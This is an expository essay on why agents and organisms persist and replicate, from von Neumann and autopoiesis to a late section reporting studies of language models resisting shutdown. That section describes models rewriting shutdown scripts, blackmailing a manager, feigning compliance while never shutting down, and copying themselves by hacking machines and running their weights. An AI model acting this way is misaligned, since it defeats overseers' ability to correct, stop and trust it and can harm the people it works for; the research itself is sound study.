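- **A description** of A, B and C together.

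The constructor follows the description and builds a second A, B and C. The copier then duplicates the description, and the control unit attaches the duplicate to the new machine, which can now do the same. The machine uses the description once as instructions and once as something to copy, so the description does not have to describe itself and the regress never starts. Biologists later found the same double use in DNA, which cells read to make proteins and copy before they divide.

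If the description also covers another device, the machine builds that device into its offspring. An accidental change in this part of the description produces offspring that differ from their parent and pass on the difference. A change in the part that covers A, B or C will usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce. Von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while machines above it can build equally or more complex ones.

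A planning agent's copy therefore inherits its goal only if the description includes it. If a robot learned its goal through experience and then built another robot from the original blueprints, the new robot would have the same body but might not have the same goal. A program can copy itself more easily, because people have already built the computers and it only needs to copy its files to another one. But its copies then depend on the same power supplies, chip factories and operating systems, so a failure in any of these could affect them all.

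### What copies cost

Copies use resources that the agent could otherwise spend on its goal. Suppose it has 100 units of resources, and its output for the year is proportional to what it has not spent on copying, as long as at least one copy survives. The agent and any spares each have a 0.1 probability of failure, as before, and fail independently. With no spares, the expected output is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If each spare takes 5 units to make, one spare raises the expected output to 95 × 0.99, or about 94, but a second lowers it to 89.9, slightly less than with no spares. If each spare takes 10 units, even one lowers the expected output to 89.1.

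Copying can also introduce errors. If each copying preserves the goal with probability 0.99 and the agent makes each copy from the previous one, the hundredth has only about a 0.37 probability of keeping the original goal. If the agent instead makes all hundred from one master, the probability is 0.99 for each, but it has to protect the master. In the branching example, each copy leaves 1.2 successors on average, so if more than one copying in six loses the goal, the average number of faithful successors drops below one. The faithful line is then certain to die out eventually, even if the whole population keeps growing.

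Even a perfect copy may not be an ally. A chess program whose goal is for programs like itself to win games benefits from a copy that wins. But if the program's goal is to hold the world title itself, the copy is its closest rival, because each program's goal is to hold the title itself, even though their code is identical. Copies that start with the same impersonal goal can also come to disagree about how to achieve it after having different experiences, and must then work to coordinate.

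### Spreading from region to region

An agent can also spread without copying itself. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model a universe divided into regions, each in one of a finite number of states. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there, and those actions may consume or produce resources. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it gives to each region's final state.

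A "cheap lunch" in this model is a plan for a region that always returns the resources the agent puts in and eventually produces extra. Solar panels are the standard example, since they take energy to make and later return it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the agent does not care about a region, and a cheap lunch there would let it do better elsewhere than it could without any outside resources, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region. This also holds if the agent does care about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

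"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" uses a toy model called the "Bit Universe" to show why an agent might take resources from a region it is indifferent to. The agent can burn a bit to get one unit of energy, or use one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose it wants as many 1s as possible in region G, which starts with four 0s, and is indifferent to region H, which also has four bits. Using G alone, it has to burn two bits to change the other two, so it ends with two 1s. If it burns all four bits in H, it can turn all four bits in G into 1s.

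Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model implies that spreading is useful to an agent that always wants more of something. Travel to a distant region can be represented as spending resources to gain new actions there, which is why they call space travel a convergent instrumental goal. The agent has reason to use a poor region even when richer ones exist, provided the region yields more resources than the agent spends on it. Delay does not matter, because the agent values only the final state.

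These results depend heavily on the agent's utility function. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, points out that designers could give the region where humans live a high weight, so that the agent would bring resources into it instead. He also suggests capping the agent's utility. With such a cap, if the agent in the Bit Universe wanted only two 1s in G, it would have no incentive to spread into H, but it would have no incentive to leave H alone either.

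The model offers little insight into replication because its agent stands outside the universe and can act in every region at once. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this also makes self-preservation awkward to represent. A physical agent has to send something to a distant region, but this could be a mine, a solar array or a simple robot. It needs to send a copy of itself only if the work there requires its own judgement and instructions sent from a distance would arrive too late.

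### Which goals replication serves

Replication is a good means to a goal that lasts a long time and does not depend on who achieves it. One example is guarding a store of seeds for a thousand years. A single guard will almost certainly fail before the end, but any faithful guard can replace it, and a few guards at separate sites are enough. A goal of making as many paperclips as possible can justify far more copies, but only while each new copy would add more paperclips than ordinary machinery made from the same materials.

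For a brief task, copying is worthwhile only if failure is likely and a spare takes few resources to make. For the robot sent to buy gum, a second robot would usually be a waste. Some goals give an agent reason not to copy itself, such as using as few resources as possible, keeping a secret or being the only one of its kind. The last goal gives an agent as strong a reason never to replicate as it does to survive, and both reasons are strong.

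## How living things keep themselves going

A bacterium, unlike the robot sent to buy gum, has no task and makes no plans, but it works constantly to stay alive because its parts wear out. Suppose a cell has 1,000 pumps in its membrane that bring in food, and a tenth of them break down every hour. It has to make about 100 new ones an hour to keep that number. If the food runs out and the cell stops making pumps, fewer than 500 are left after seven hours. If it needs at least 500 to bring in enough food to make new ones, it can't recover after that, even if food becomes plentiful again.

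Real turnover can be much faster. An adult human contains perhaps 100 grams of ATP, the molecule that carries energy around cells, but uses and remakes tens of kilograms of it a day.

The chemist Ilya Prigogine used the term "dissipative structure" for a system that keeps its order only while energy or matter flows through it. The usual laboratory example is a thin layer of oil on a hot plate. When the bottom is sufficiently hotter than the top, the oil forms a regular pattern of rolling currents, which disappears when the heating stops. The second law of thermodynamics allows such order because the structure passes entropy (roughly, disorder) to its surroundings. An organism does the same when it takes in food and gives off heat and waste.

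This explains why living things need a flow, but not why they seek one. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen (2026) points out that a river does nothing to refill itself in a drought, whereas a plant in dry soil grows its roots deeper. Gravity drives the river's flow from outside, while the plant has to drive part of its flow itself.

### Autopoiesis and essential variables

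In *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela tried to define what distinguishes a living thing, such as a plant, from a river. They define an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produces components, and those components regenerate the network and mark it off as a distinct unit. In a cell, DNA helps to specify proteins, and proteins speed up the reactions that make more DNA, more proteins and the fats of the membrane, which holds the cell together. A car also has many interlocking processes, but none of them makes car parts. Maturana and Varela call such a machine allopoietic because it produces something other than itself.

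*Autopoiesis* (Varela, Maturana and Uribe, 1974) describes a computer model of a minimal self-maintaining system. A catalyst on a grid turns simple particles into links, which join into a closed chain around it. The links decay at random, but an intact chain holds the catalyst inside, where it keeps making new links, so a loose link can usually plug a gap.

The theory borrows from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby used the term "essential variables" for quantities that an organism must keep within limits to live, such as body temperature and blood sugar. The number of working pumps in the first example is an essential variable with a lower limit of 500. Ashby also built a machine, the homeostat, that kept its variables within limits without a plan for doing so. It had four connected units, each with a moving magnet.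 Whenever a magnet swung too far, a switch changed that unit's settings at random, and this repeated until all four magnets settled near the centre.

Maturana and Varela treat an autopoietic system as a homeostat that holds its own organisation steady. A cell can replace every molecule it contains and remain the same cell, as long as the network of processes that produces those molecules keeps running.

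### How a bacterium turns towards food

Bacterial chemotaxis, the movement of bacteria towards some chemicals and away from others, is one of the best-understood examples of behaviour that keeps a cell alive. *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, swims in fairly straight runs, with brief tumbles between them that change its direction. *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* explains that most bacteria are too small to detect a difference in concentration between their two ends, so they compare the current concentration with that of the recent past.

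Suppose the cell is swimming away from food, so that the concentration around it falls. *Escherichia coli Remodels the Chemotaxis Pathway for Swarming* describes the chain of reactions that connects the receptors to the motors:

1. Fewer food molecules bind to the receptors in the cell's membrane.
2. Bound food holds back CheA, an enzyme attached to the receptors. With less food bound, CheA becomes more active and passes more phosphate groups to a small protein, CheY.
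3. CheY with its phosphate drifts to the motors that turn the flagella, the long filaments the cell swims with, and makes them more likely to switch from counterclockwise to clockwise.
4. Flagella that turn counterclockwise form a bundle and push the cell forward. When they turn clockwise they fly apart, and the cell tumbles.
5. Another protein, CheZ, removes the phosphate from CheY. The flagella bundle again, and the cell swims off in a new direction.
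6. Meanwhile CheA has also activated CheB, which removes small chemical tags (methyl groups) from the receptors. This gradually returns CheA to its normal activity, even if the food concentration stays low.

The tags act as a short memory. They change more slowly than food binds, so binding reflects the current concentration and the tags reflect the concentration a little earlier. If food is becoming scarcer, the mismatch raises CheA's activity and the cell tumbles sooner. If it is becoming more plentiful, CheA's activity drops and the run lasts longer. According to *An Agent-Based Model of Signal Transduction in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, the system responds when the number of occupied receptors changes by about one part in a thousand.

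The cell can drift towards food without ever working out where the food is. Suppose it can swim only left or right, with equal chances after each tumble, and that tumbles take no time. If runs towards the food last 1.5 seconds on average and runs away from it last 1 second, the cell gains half a second's swimming towards the food in every 2.5 seconds. It therefore drifts towards the food at a fifth of its swimming speed.

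*E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food, as Julius Adler reported in *Chemoreceptors in Bacteria* (1969). It follows whatever binds to the right receptors, which usually leads it to something nutritious.

### Signals that stand in for death

An animal that ate every berry it found could die from a poisonous one. A bitter taste makes it spit the berry out before the poison can kill it. The psychologist Donald Campbell called mechanisms of this kind vicarious selectors, because they reject a harmful choice in place of selection by death. Natural selection shaped such signals.

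Campbell arranged vicarious selectors in a hierarchy. A cell membrane, which lets some molecules in and keeps others out, is near the bottom. Pain is higher up and makes an animal pull back from a thorny bush. In Heylighen's example, a more advanced animal sees the bush, imagines the pain and walks round it. This is a simple form of planning to avoid pain, and the animal need not know that wounds can kill.

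People born unable to feel pain can learn that injuries are dangerous, but this knowledge is a poor substitute for a signal that works all the time. They still often burn themselves or break bones without noticing, and some die young.

The signals have limits, since a sweet fruit can be poisonous. They mainly protect an organism from dangers its ancestors met often, and may not protect it from new ones.

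### Whether self-maintenance is a goal

Some philosophers argue that self-maintenance gives a system a goal of its own, which no designer or user has to supply. Baruch Spinoza anticipated this view in his *Ethics* (1677), where he wrote that each thing strives, as far as it can, to persevere in its being. He took this striving, or *conatus*, to be the thing's essence. He applied the idea to everything, including stones, and held that only an outside cause can destroy a thing, though a burning candle looks like a counterexample because it uses itself up.

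Modern defenders of teleology apply it to a narrower class of things. In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2014) argue that an organism's activity helps maintain the conditions it needs to exist. For example, the heart pumps blood, which feeds the body that keeps the heart alive. They identify the organism's goal with these conditions. A knife's purpose, by contrast, comes from the people who make and use it, and cutting bread does nothing to maintain the knife.

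They require "closure" as well as a causal loop, and they define it in terms of constraints, which are structures that channel a flow of matter or energy, as blood vessels channel blood. An organism has closure because its constraints depend on one another for their upkeep.

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) use the same idea to define biological function in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*. Pumping is the heart's function because it helps to maintain the organisation that maintains the heart. On the more common view in philosophy, the heart's function is whatever past hearts did that explains why animals have hearts now. If chemists assembled a working cell from scratch, its membrane would have a function at once on the organisational account, but not on a view that requires a history of natural selection.

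Maturana and Varela, whose work helped to inspire this account, reject its conclusion. They call living systems "purposeless" and say that purposes belong to an observer's description. In their view, a cell changes state because of how its parts interact, and mentioning a later goal adds nothing to that explanation. Defenders of the organisational account can agree that no future state causes the cell's present behaviour. They claim that the heart's earlier beats are part of the reason it still exists today.

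Much of this dispute is about what to call a goal. The organisational account provides a standard for judging when a heart is failing, but it doesn't supply a motive. It also gives no reason to expect an organism to resist every threat to its existence. An organism resists the threats that its mechanisms can detect and counter.

### Information that a system needs to survive

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose a way to measure how much a system's existence depends on information about its surroundings. The scientist chooses a system, an environment, a period of time and a measure of "viability", or how far the system still exists. The next step is to scramble the correlations between system and environment and see what changes:

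Value of information = viability at the end − viability at the end after scrambling

A bird that has hidden food and remembers where would be more likely to die within the year if we moved it to a different forest. Rocks swapped between fields would be no more likely to crumble within a year, and a hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air would be in much the same state an hour later. Information about its surroundings therefore helps the bird survive, but does very little to preserve the rock or the hurricane, although a rock may outlast any bird. Information can also make survival less likely, as in a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it.

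Some information makes no difference to an agent's survival. In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's model, an agent starts in the middle of five places in a row, one of which holds food. It has exact information about where the food is, which amounts to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. But it can eat food up to one place away, so it can reach food in any of the three middle places without moving. It needs only enough information to distinguish the left end, the right end and the middle, which is about 1.37 bits.

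One measure of viability is low entropy, which means that the system probably occupies one of a small number of states. Low entropy is necessary for life, since only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium. It isn't sufficient for life, and it doesn't track a system's identity, because a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy. In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) use expected lifetime instead. They simulated a forager that heads for any food it detects, and added noise to its sense of direction. They ran 10,000 trials at each of 200 noise levels. Small amounts of noise made almost no difference, but above a threshold the forager's lifetime fell sharply. Small errors do little harm because the forager only has to get close to the food. If it detects food ten steps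 away and can collect anything within one step, it can be almost six degrees off course and still eat.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses what counts as viability, so the measure can't establish that survival is the system's own goal. They defend the choice partly by arguing that an agent almost always has to exist to achieve anything else, which is the planning argument again. The measure also applies to systems that don't produce themselves. If viability means running time, information about the way to its charging dock is valuable to a robot vacuum cleaner, even though the robot makes none of its own parts.

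### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle describes perception and action as two ways of reducing the same quantity. An organism that stays alive spends most of its time in a small set of states, so other states are "surprising" for it, as being out of water is for a fish. The surprise of a sensory state s is −ln p(s), where p(s) is its probability under the organism's model of the world. This is usually too hard to calculate, so Friston proposes that organisms reduce an upper limit on it, the free energy:

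F = −ln p(s) + D

D measures how far the organism's estimate of what caused s is from the best estimate its model allows, and is never negative. The organism can lower D by improving its estimate, or it can act to bring about less surprising sensations. The principle therefore adds learning and prediction to Ashby's idea of keeping essential variables within limits.

Critics have asked why such an organism wouldn't stay in a dark room, where little ever surprises it. Friston, Thornton and Clark replied in 2012 that a dark room is surprising to a creature whose model predicts food and movement. But the explanation then depends entirely on the model, and a theorist can give a creature whatever expectations fit its behaviour. Later versions of the principle cover any system with a suitable statistical boundary. On a broad reading this includes stones, so the principle can't be used to identify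 which systems will act to survive. Bruineberg and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), argue that such a boundary can be a feature of the scientist's model and doesn't by itself identify a living agent.

### What separates a cell from a candle flame

A candle flame also helps to maintain the conditions it needs to burn. Its heat melts the wax, the wick draws the liquid up, and the heat turns it into vapour, which burns and produces more heat. Hot gas rises and draws in fresh air from below.

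The flame doesn't meet Maturana and Varela's definition of autopoiesis, or self-production, because it uses up the wick and wax that organise the burning and doesn't make more. They exclude autocatalysis, in which the products of a reaction speed up the same reaction, for a similar reason. The container that holds the chemicals together doesn't depend on the reaction. The philosopher Miguel García-Valdecasas argues in *On the naturalisation of teleology* (2022) that autocatalysis does meet the definition but still has no goal. If he is right, self-production isn't enough to give a system a goal.

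Closure is a stricter test, since it requires several constraints that maintain one another. But Mossio and Bich report that researchers disagree about simpler cases. In a flame, the column of rising gas is arguably a structure that is maintained by the burning and channels air to it. If one such constraint is enough, both flames and hurricanes have goals.

Regulation is a more useful dividing line than self-production for predicting behaviour. When the wax runs low, a candle flame just shrinks. A starving bacterium can change direction or switch to another sugar, and some species form tough spores. Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005) that self-production alone separates only the living from the dead. He thought a system must also monitor its state and respond before it reaches the limit of what it can survive, or conditions can't get better or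 worse from its own point of view. Regulation comes in degrees, whereas Maturana and Varela hold that a system either is autopoietic (self-producing) or isn't. Heylighen relies partly on self-production when he concludes that language models have no drive of their own to survive.

### Survival without reproduction

A mule can feed itself, heal its wounds and avoid danger for thirty years or more, but it almost never has offspring. Horses have 64 chromosomes and donkeys 62, and the mule's 63 don't pair up properly when its body makes eggs or sperm. The mule is still alive by every test above. Maturana and Varela argue that reproduction can't be part of the definition of life, because a system has to exist before it can reproduce. Self-maintenance is therefore a reason to expect persistence but not replication. The flame is almost the reverse, since it can spread from one candle to a hundred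 others but doesn't make its own parts.

Even in a mule, which is almost always sterile, cells divide to replace lost skin and blood. Growth can also push a single cell towards dividing. If a spherical cell doubles in volume, its surface grows only about 1.59 times, which leaves 21 per cent less membrane to feed each unit of volume. Splitting into two cells of the original size restores the ratio. A cell can also avoid the problem by not growing, and most human nerve cells last for decades without dividing.

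Reproduction is a problem for the organisational account, because a stallion's sperm do nothing to keep the stallion alive. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno replied in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (2011) that parents and offspring together form a longer-lasting organisation, which sperm help to maintain. This gives sperm a function, but it means that what survives is the line of descent rather than the animal. It also doesn't explain why so many organisms risk their own survival to continue that line, which is usually explained by selection.

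## Survival behaviour in language models

Language models are a useful test case because they can plan, but people maintain the hardware they run on. A language model is a program trained first to predict human text and then to follow instructions. Developers turn it into an agent by giving it tools, such as access to files or email. Like the chess program, the agent can work out that a shutdown would end its task. If it acts to stay in operation, the reason can't be a need for constant upkeep like a cell's.

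### A simulated world with food and death

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) had eight language models control agents on a 30-by-30 grid. The world resembles Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which agents gather sugar to live. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, gains 50 from a food source, and dies if it runs out of energy. It can also use 150 units to produce an offspring, give energy to a neighbour, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

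The researchers told the agents these rules but did not tell them to survive or reproduce. The rules still hinted strongly at a survival game by listing reproduction and killing among the available actions. Each turn, the agents also saw their age, parent and descendants. This information could have led even a model with no tendency to preserve itself to infer that it was in such a game.

Masumori and Ikegami studied reproduction on its own in only one model, GPT-4o-mini, with plenty of food and no sharing or attacking. The population grew exponentially over 200 steps, and few agents died. Most agents reproduced almost as soon as they had enough energy, though they had little else to use it for. In a later run with all the actions available and a limit of 60 agents, GPT-4o agents often shared energy and occasionally attacked, while GPT-4.1-mini agents kept trying to reproduce and rarely shared.

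In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, and two Gemini 2.5 models attacked in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave energy away in 83 per cent of trials. These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, so each probably comes from six trials. When the researchers added a sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent.

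The study's best-known result comes from a task in which agents had to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. On safe ground, seven of the eight models always complied. When the only route crossed poison, compliance fell from 100 to 33 per cent in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time.

Even the refusals may not show that an agent put survival above its task. The researchers had warned that anyone who stepped on the poison would die soon. The three models that always complied advanced about 7 squares on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe route to the same treasure, which suggests that the poison killed them on the way. An agent that foresaw this could have refused because crossing would not help it complete the task.

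### The shutdown and replacement tests of 2025

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models saw a notice that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that in the first trials, OpenAI's o3 disabled or rewrote the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told o3 to allow the shutdown, it still disabled or rewrote the script in 7 of 100. Claude and Gemini models almost always let the script run.

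Palisade later tested thirteen models, and Thorstad describes the results in "Revisiting the shutdown problem". Without an instruction to allow shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted it in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. With that instruction, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when Palisade told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

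Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three of the models that complying meant continuing to ask for the next problem. All three stopped resisting. They also stopped when the researchers explained that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A strong survival drive should have increased resistance in this case. But Palisade found that models already prone to resist did so slightly more often when told that they would never run again.

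Anthropic's test, published in 2025 as *Agentic Misalignment*, gave Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's email. The messages showed that a manager planned to shut the model down at 5 pm and that he was having an affair. In the main version of the test, Claude threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs. In another version, Anthropic asked the model to consider whether the situation was real, and it used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was being tested (cited in Zhang, Li and colleagues, *SurvAIval*, 2026). Rules against such conduct reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it.

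Anthropic also tested goal conflict and the threat of replacement separately. Some models leaked confidential documents when the new direction of the company in the scenario conflicted with their goal, even though nobody threatened to replace them. Others behaved harmfully when they faced replacement but had no such conflict. A threat to survival was therefore not the only thing that led to harmful behaviour in these scenarios.

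### What newer models do

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) tested 23 models on 1,000 fictional decisions about software upgrades. Each model judged every case twice from the same performance figures, once as the system in use and once as its proposed successor. The researchers counted self-preservation when a model recommended keeping the old system while in the role of that system, but replacing it while in the role of the successor. Thirteen models did this in more than 40 per cent of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did it in 3.5 per cent. The bias was strongest when the successor was less than two percentage points better. In those cases, models made up switching costs when they were the system in use and dismissed them when they were the successor.

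This test doesn't distinguish caring about survival from playing an assigned role. A debater who always argues for whichever side the organisers assign would score 100 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues test fifteen models, including some from late 2026, as agents that can take actions. In each of 142 scenarios, a simulated person asks the agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown, hand its work over to a replacement or report its own fault. Two language models judge the agent's conduct, and fixed rules check what it did with its tools. In one case, an agent working as a research assistant learns that stopping for a security update would mean permanent deletion. It says it will keep running in the background, and never shuts down.

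The agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse such outcomes in 26.4 per cent of episodes. In 70 per cent of those, or about 18 per cent of all episodes, the person didn't get the outcome they needed. The agents most often resisted requests to give up access or computing power, at 69 per cent. In 43 per cent of the cases of self-preservation, the agent appeared to comply in the conversation but had never taken the step it promised or claimed.

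Zhang and colleagues wrote the scenarios to put pressure on the agents, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. The rates varied widely between models, from 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for the company's older Gemini 3.1 Pro. A more advanced model therefore doesn't necessarily resist more.

Zhang and colleagues also lowered one source of pressure at a time. When the agent faced restriction instead of deletion, it blocked the outcome in 12 per cent of episodes, down from 24 per cent. Only this change reduced the cases in which agents cited their own fate. Four other changes, including those to oversight or to the request, reduced the cases in which agents cited the task.

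### How far models can copy themselves

An agent could also try to escape shutdown by copying itself. In one of Apollo Research's 2024 tests, OpenAI's o1 had a strong goal and found messages about its coming replacement. It tried to copy itself and interfere with the replacement in about 2 per cent of runs. To succeed outside a test, an agent would need several practical skills.

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, divided these skills into four groups. An agent has to obtain its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), run them on new computers, acquire money or computing power, and keep control of the computers. UK AISI's *RepliBench* tests these skills with 20 families of tasks. In 15 of the families, the best of seven models had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This is a low standard,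 since a model that succeeds in only 7 per cent of attempts would meet it.

The models UK AISI tested could rent servers and handle cryptocurrency, but they failed identity checks and struggled to set up copies that kept running. Each step was tested separately, and an agent that has to complete all of them will fail more often. If each of four steps had an independent 50% chance of success, an agent would complete all four one time in sixteen.

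By May 2026, language models could break into test computers with security flaws and install a working model on them. Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports success rates of 6 to 19 per cent for one open model from the Qwen family and 33 per cent for a smaller one. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81 per cent, but it was not replicating itself, because it installed Qwen's weights instead of its own.

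A successful Qwen copy could make another. A line of copies can keep growing only if each leaves more than one successor on average, as in the branching example earlier. Each copy would therefore need to try at least four computers at a success rate of 33 per cent, and at least 17 at 6 per cent.

Security experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* doubted that large models could spread this way in practice. Moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would probably attract attention. Small models would have less trouble, and a warning about them made the news in October 2026.

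ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reported that small models might replicate autonomously by the end of the year. The story links to *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a post from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team that makes a more conditional forecast. GLM-5.2 and stronger models could already complete the whole replication process in simplified tests. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to reach that level by the end of the year, and think that small replicators carrying their own weights "may be possible soon after".

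Simplifications in Anthropic's tests affect how far the results apply. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters story, notes that Anthropic had removed some security steps. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that in one test GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials, but that Anthropic called this an upper bound. Saxton also quotes Anthropic as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

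Such a replicator would be slow. Anthropic ran a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 cheap television boxes, and it produced about 23 tokens (words or parts of words) a minute. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to take days to double. If the number doubled every three days and nothing stopped it, one copy would still become about 1,000 in a month, with no central machine to switch off. Zhou and Freeman forecast what models will be able to do, but give no probability that a model would try to replicate itself unprompted.

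### Why the models resist

Palisade's results are easiest to explain as trained task completion. Developers reward models for finishing problems, and a shutdown notice is one more obstacle to finishing. This explains why clear instructions worked so well. The explanation is less convincing for Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, where shutting down or giving up access is often what the person needs, so a model trained only to complete tasks should do it.

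Masumori and Ikegami favour imitation as the explanation for survival behaviour in language models. Human writing contains a lot of reasoning about survival, and a model that learns to predict the writing may learn the reasoning too. The training text also includes fiction about machines that refuse to be switched off. Imitation would explain why one sentence about a game changed GPT-4o's behaviour so much. It is also consistent with one agent ending a message to its victim with "No hard feelings," which had no effect on the agent's energy but is what a character in a story might say. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent merely playing such a character can still do real harm once it has tools.

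The evidence for instrumental reasoning, in which the model works out that it must keep running to reach its goal, is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that higher stakes increased resistance, as this explanation predicts. Migliarini and colleagues found less bias when they described the successor as a continuation of the model, which makes sense if the model cares about its goal more than about itself. But they also found that longer reasoning reduced the bias, for example from 77 to 33 per cent between two versions of the same Qwen model. If the models were working out that survival is useful, more reasoning should have strengthened the bias, unless it also helped them notice their inconsistency.

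Some of the behaviour may come from the design of the tests. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of self-preservation and calls their evidence weakly positive. In one, a harmful act was the only way for the model to keep pursuing its goal, so the model may just have been solving the problem it was given. In the other, the behaviour became much rarer when the researchers removed explicit information about a plan to change the model's values. Neither study looked for slower strategies, such as hiding abilities or gathering resources in advance. Artificial tests can also understate the problem, since Claude Opus 4 used blackmail far less often when it concluded it was in a test.

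No single explanation covers all these results. Imitation and instrumental reasoning are especially hard to separate, because a model that imitates a person making plans is also making plans. A better experiment would keep the story the same and vary only whether the model's survival helps its goal.

### From resistance to catastrophe

Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will unless developers intervene. He doesn't think this shows that they would resist when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. He gives four reasons, all based on Palisade's study: the task involved no serious harm, it was a single study of a single task, most of the persistent resistance came from one model, and clearer instructions removed the resistance in DeepMind's follow-up.

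Zhang and colleagues' results weaken two of these objections, because all fifteen models they tested showed some self-preservation and the scenarios cover nine kinds of decision. Clearer instructions might still reduce this behaviour, since the simulated person often leaves the decision to the agent instead of giving an order. Some scenarios also involve harm to people, such as one in which an agent needs to report that its own checks on drug doses were faulty. But none of these harms is close to the catastrophe in Thorstad's argument, and an agent that delays reporting faulty checks might behave quite differently if millions of lives were at risk.

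### Heylighen's objection

Heylighen argues that language models have no drive to survive because, unlike organisms, they don't produce themselves. They produce answers for people, and data centre staff keep their electricity flowing. Between prompts they do nothing, so they have no activity of their own for a threat to interrupt. He says they have "acquired preferences", learned from text and training, but no "inherent values".

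The experiments mostly support the view that language models don't have survival drives like those of animals. Telling GPT-4o that it was in a game almost eliminated its attacks, whereas telling an animal the same thing wouldn't remove its hunger. The large differences between models also suggest that survival behaviour depends more on training than on any need that all such systems share.

Heylighen goes further and says that a model would take no measures of its own if its power failed or its processors overheated. Agents in Zhang and colleagues' study did take measures against shutdown. Heylighen could reply that these agents were serving goals acquired from users or from text. He accepts that a model might consider blackmail to help a user keep a job, though he expects developers to prevent such obvious wrongs with safeguards. But if acquired goals can lead an agent to resist shutdown,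 the lack of an inherent survival drive is much less reassuring, because a person trying to switch the agent off faces the same resistance either way.

He also rejects the planning argument, saying that no computer could work through all the consequences of its actions. A chess game with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns allows about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. This rules out a perfect planner, but chess programs beat world champions without examining every sequence. An agent needs only a short chain of reasoning to see that being deleted would stop it from finishing a task.

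Heylighen thinks models avoid this explosion of possibilities by predicting plausible text, and that they absorb human ethics in the process because most authors write what their readers will find acceptable. But these authors also write about people who fight to stay alive, so models can learn that behaviour too.

The kind of replicator Zhou and Freeman describe would come closer to meeting Heylighen's condition. If new copies replaced failed ones, the population would maintain itself in one respect, but people would still have to make every device it ran on.

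## How selection favours what lasts and what spreads

Selection needs neither foresight nor self-repair, so it can act on things that do nothing to stay in existence. Suppose a field contains 1,000 stone posts and 1,000 wooden ones, and nobody repairs or replaces them. The hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a post still standing falls, is 1 per cent a year for stone and 5 per cent for wood. With a constant hazard rate h, the expected fraction still standing after t years is e^(−ht):

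| Years | Stone posts | Wooden posts | Total | Stone's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| 50 | 607 | 82 | 689 | 88% |
| 100 | 368 | 7 | 375 | 98% |

The average hazard rate of the posts still standing falls from 3 per cent to about 1.5 per cent in the first 50 years, although no post has become tougher. A visitor who saw the field after a century might think the farmer had chosen stone because it lasts.

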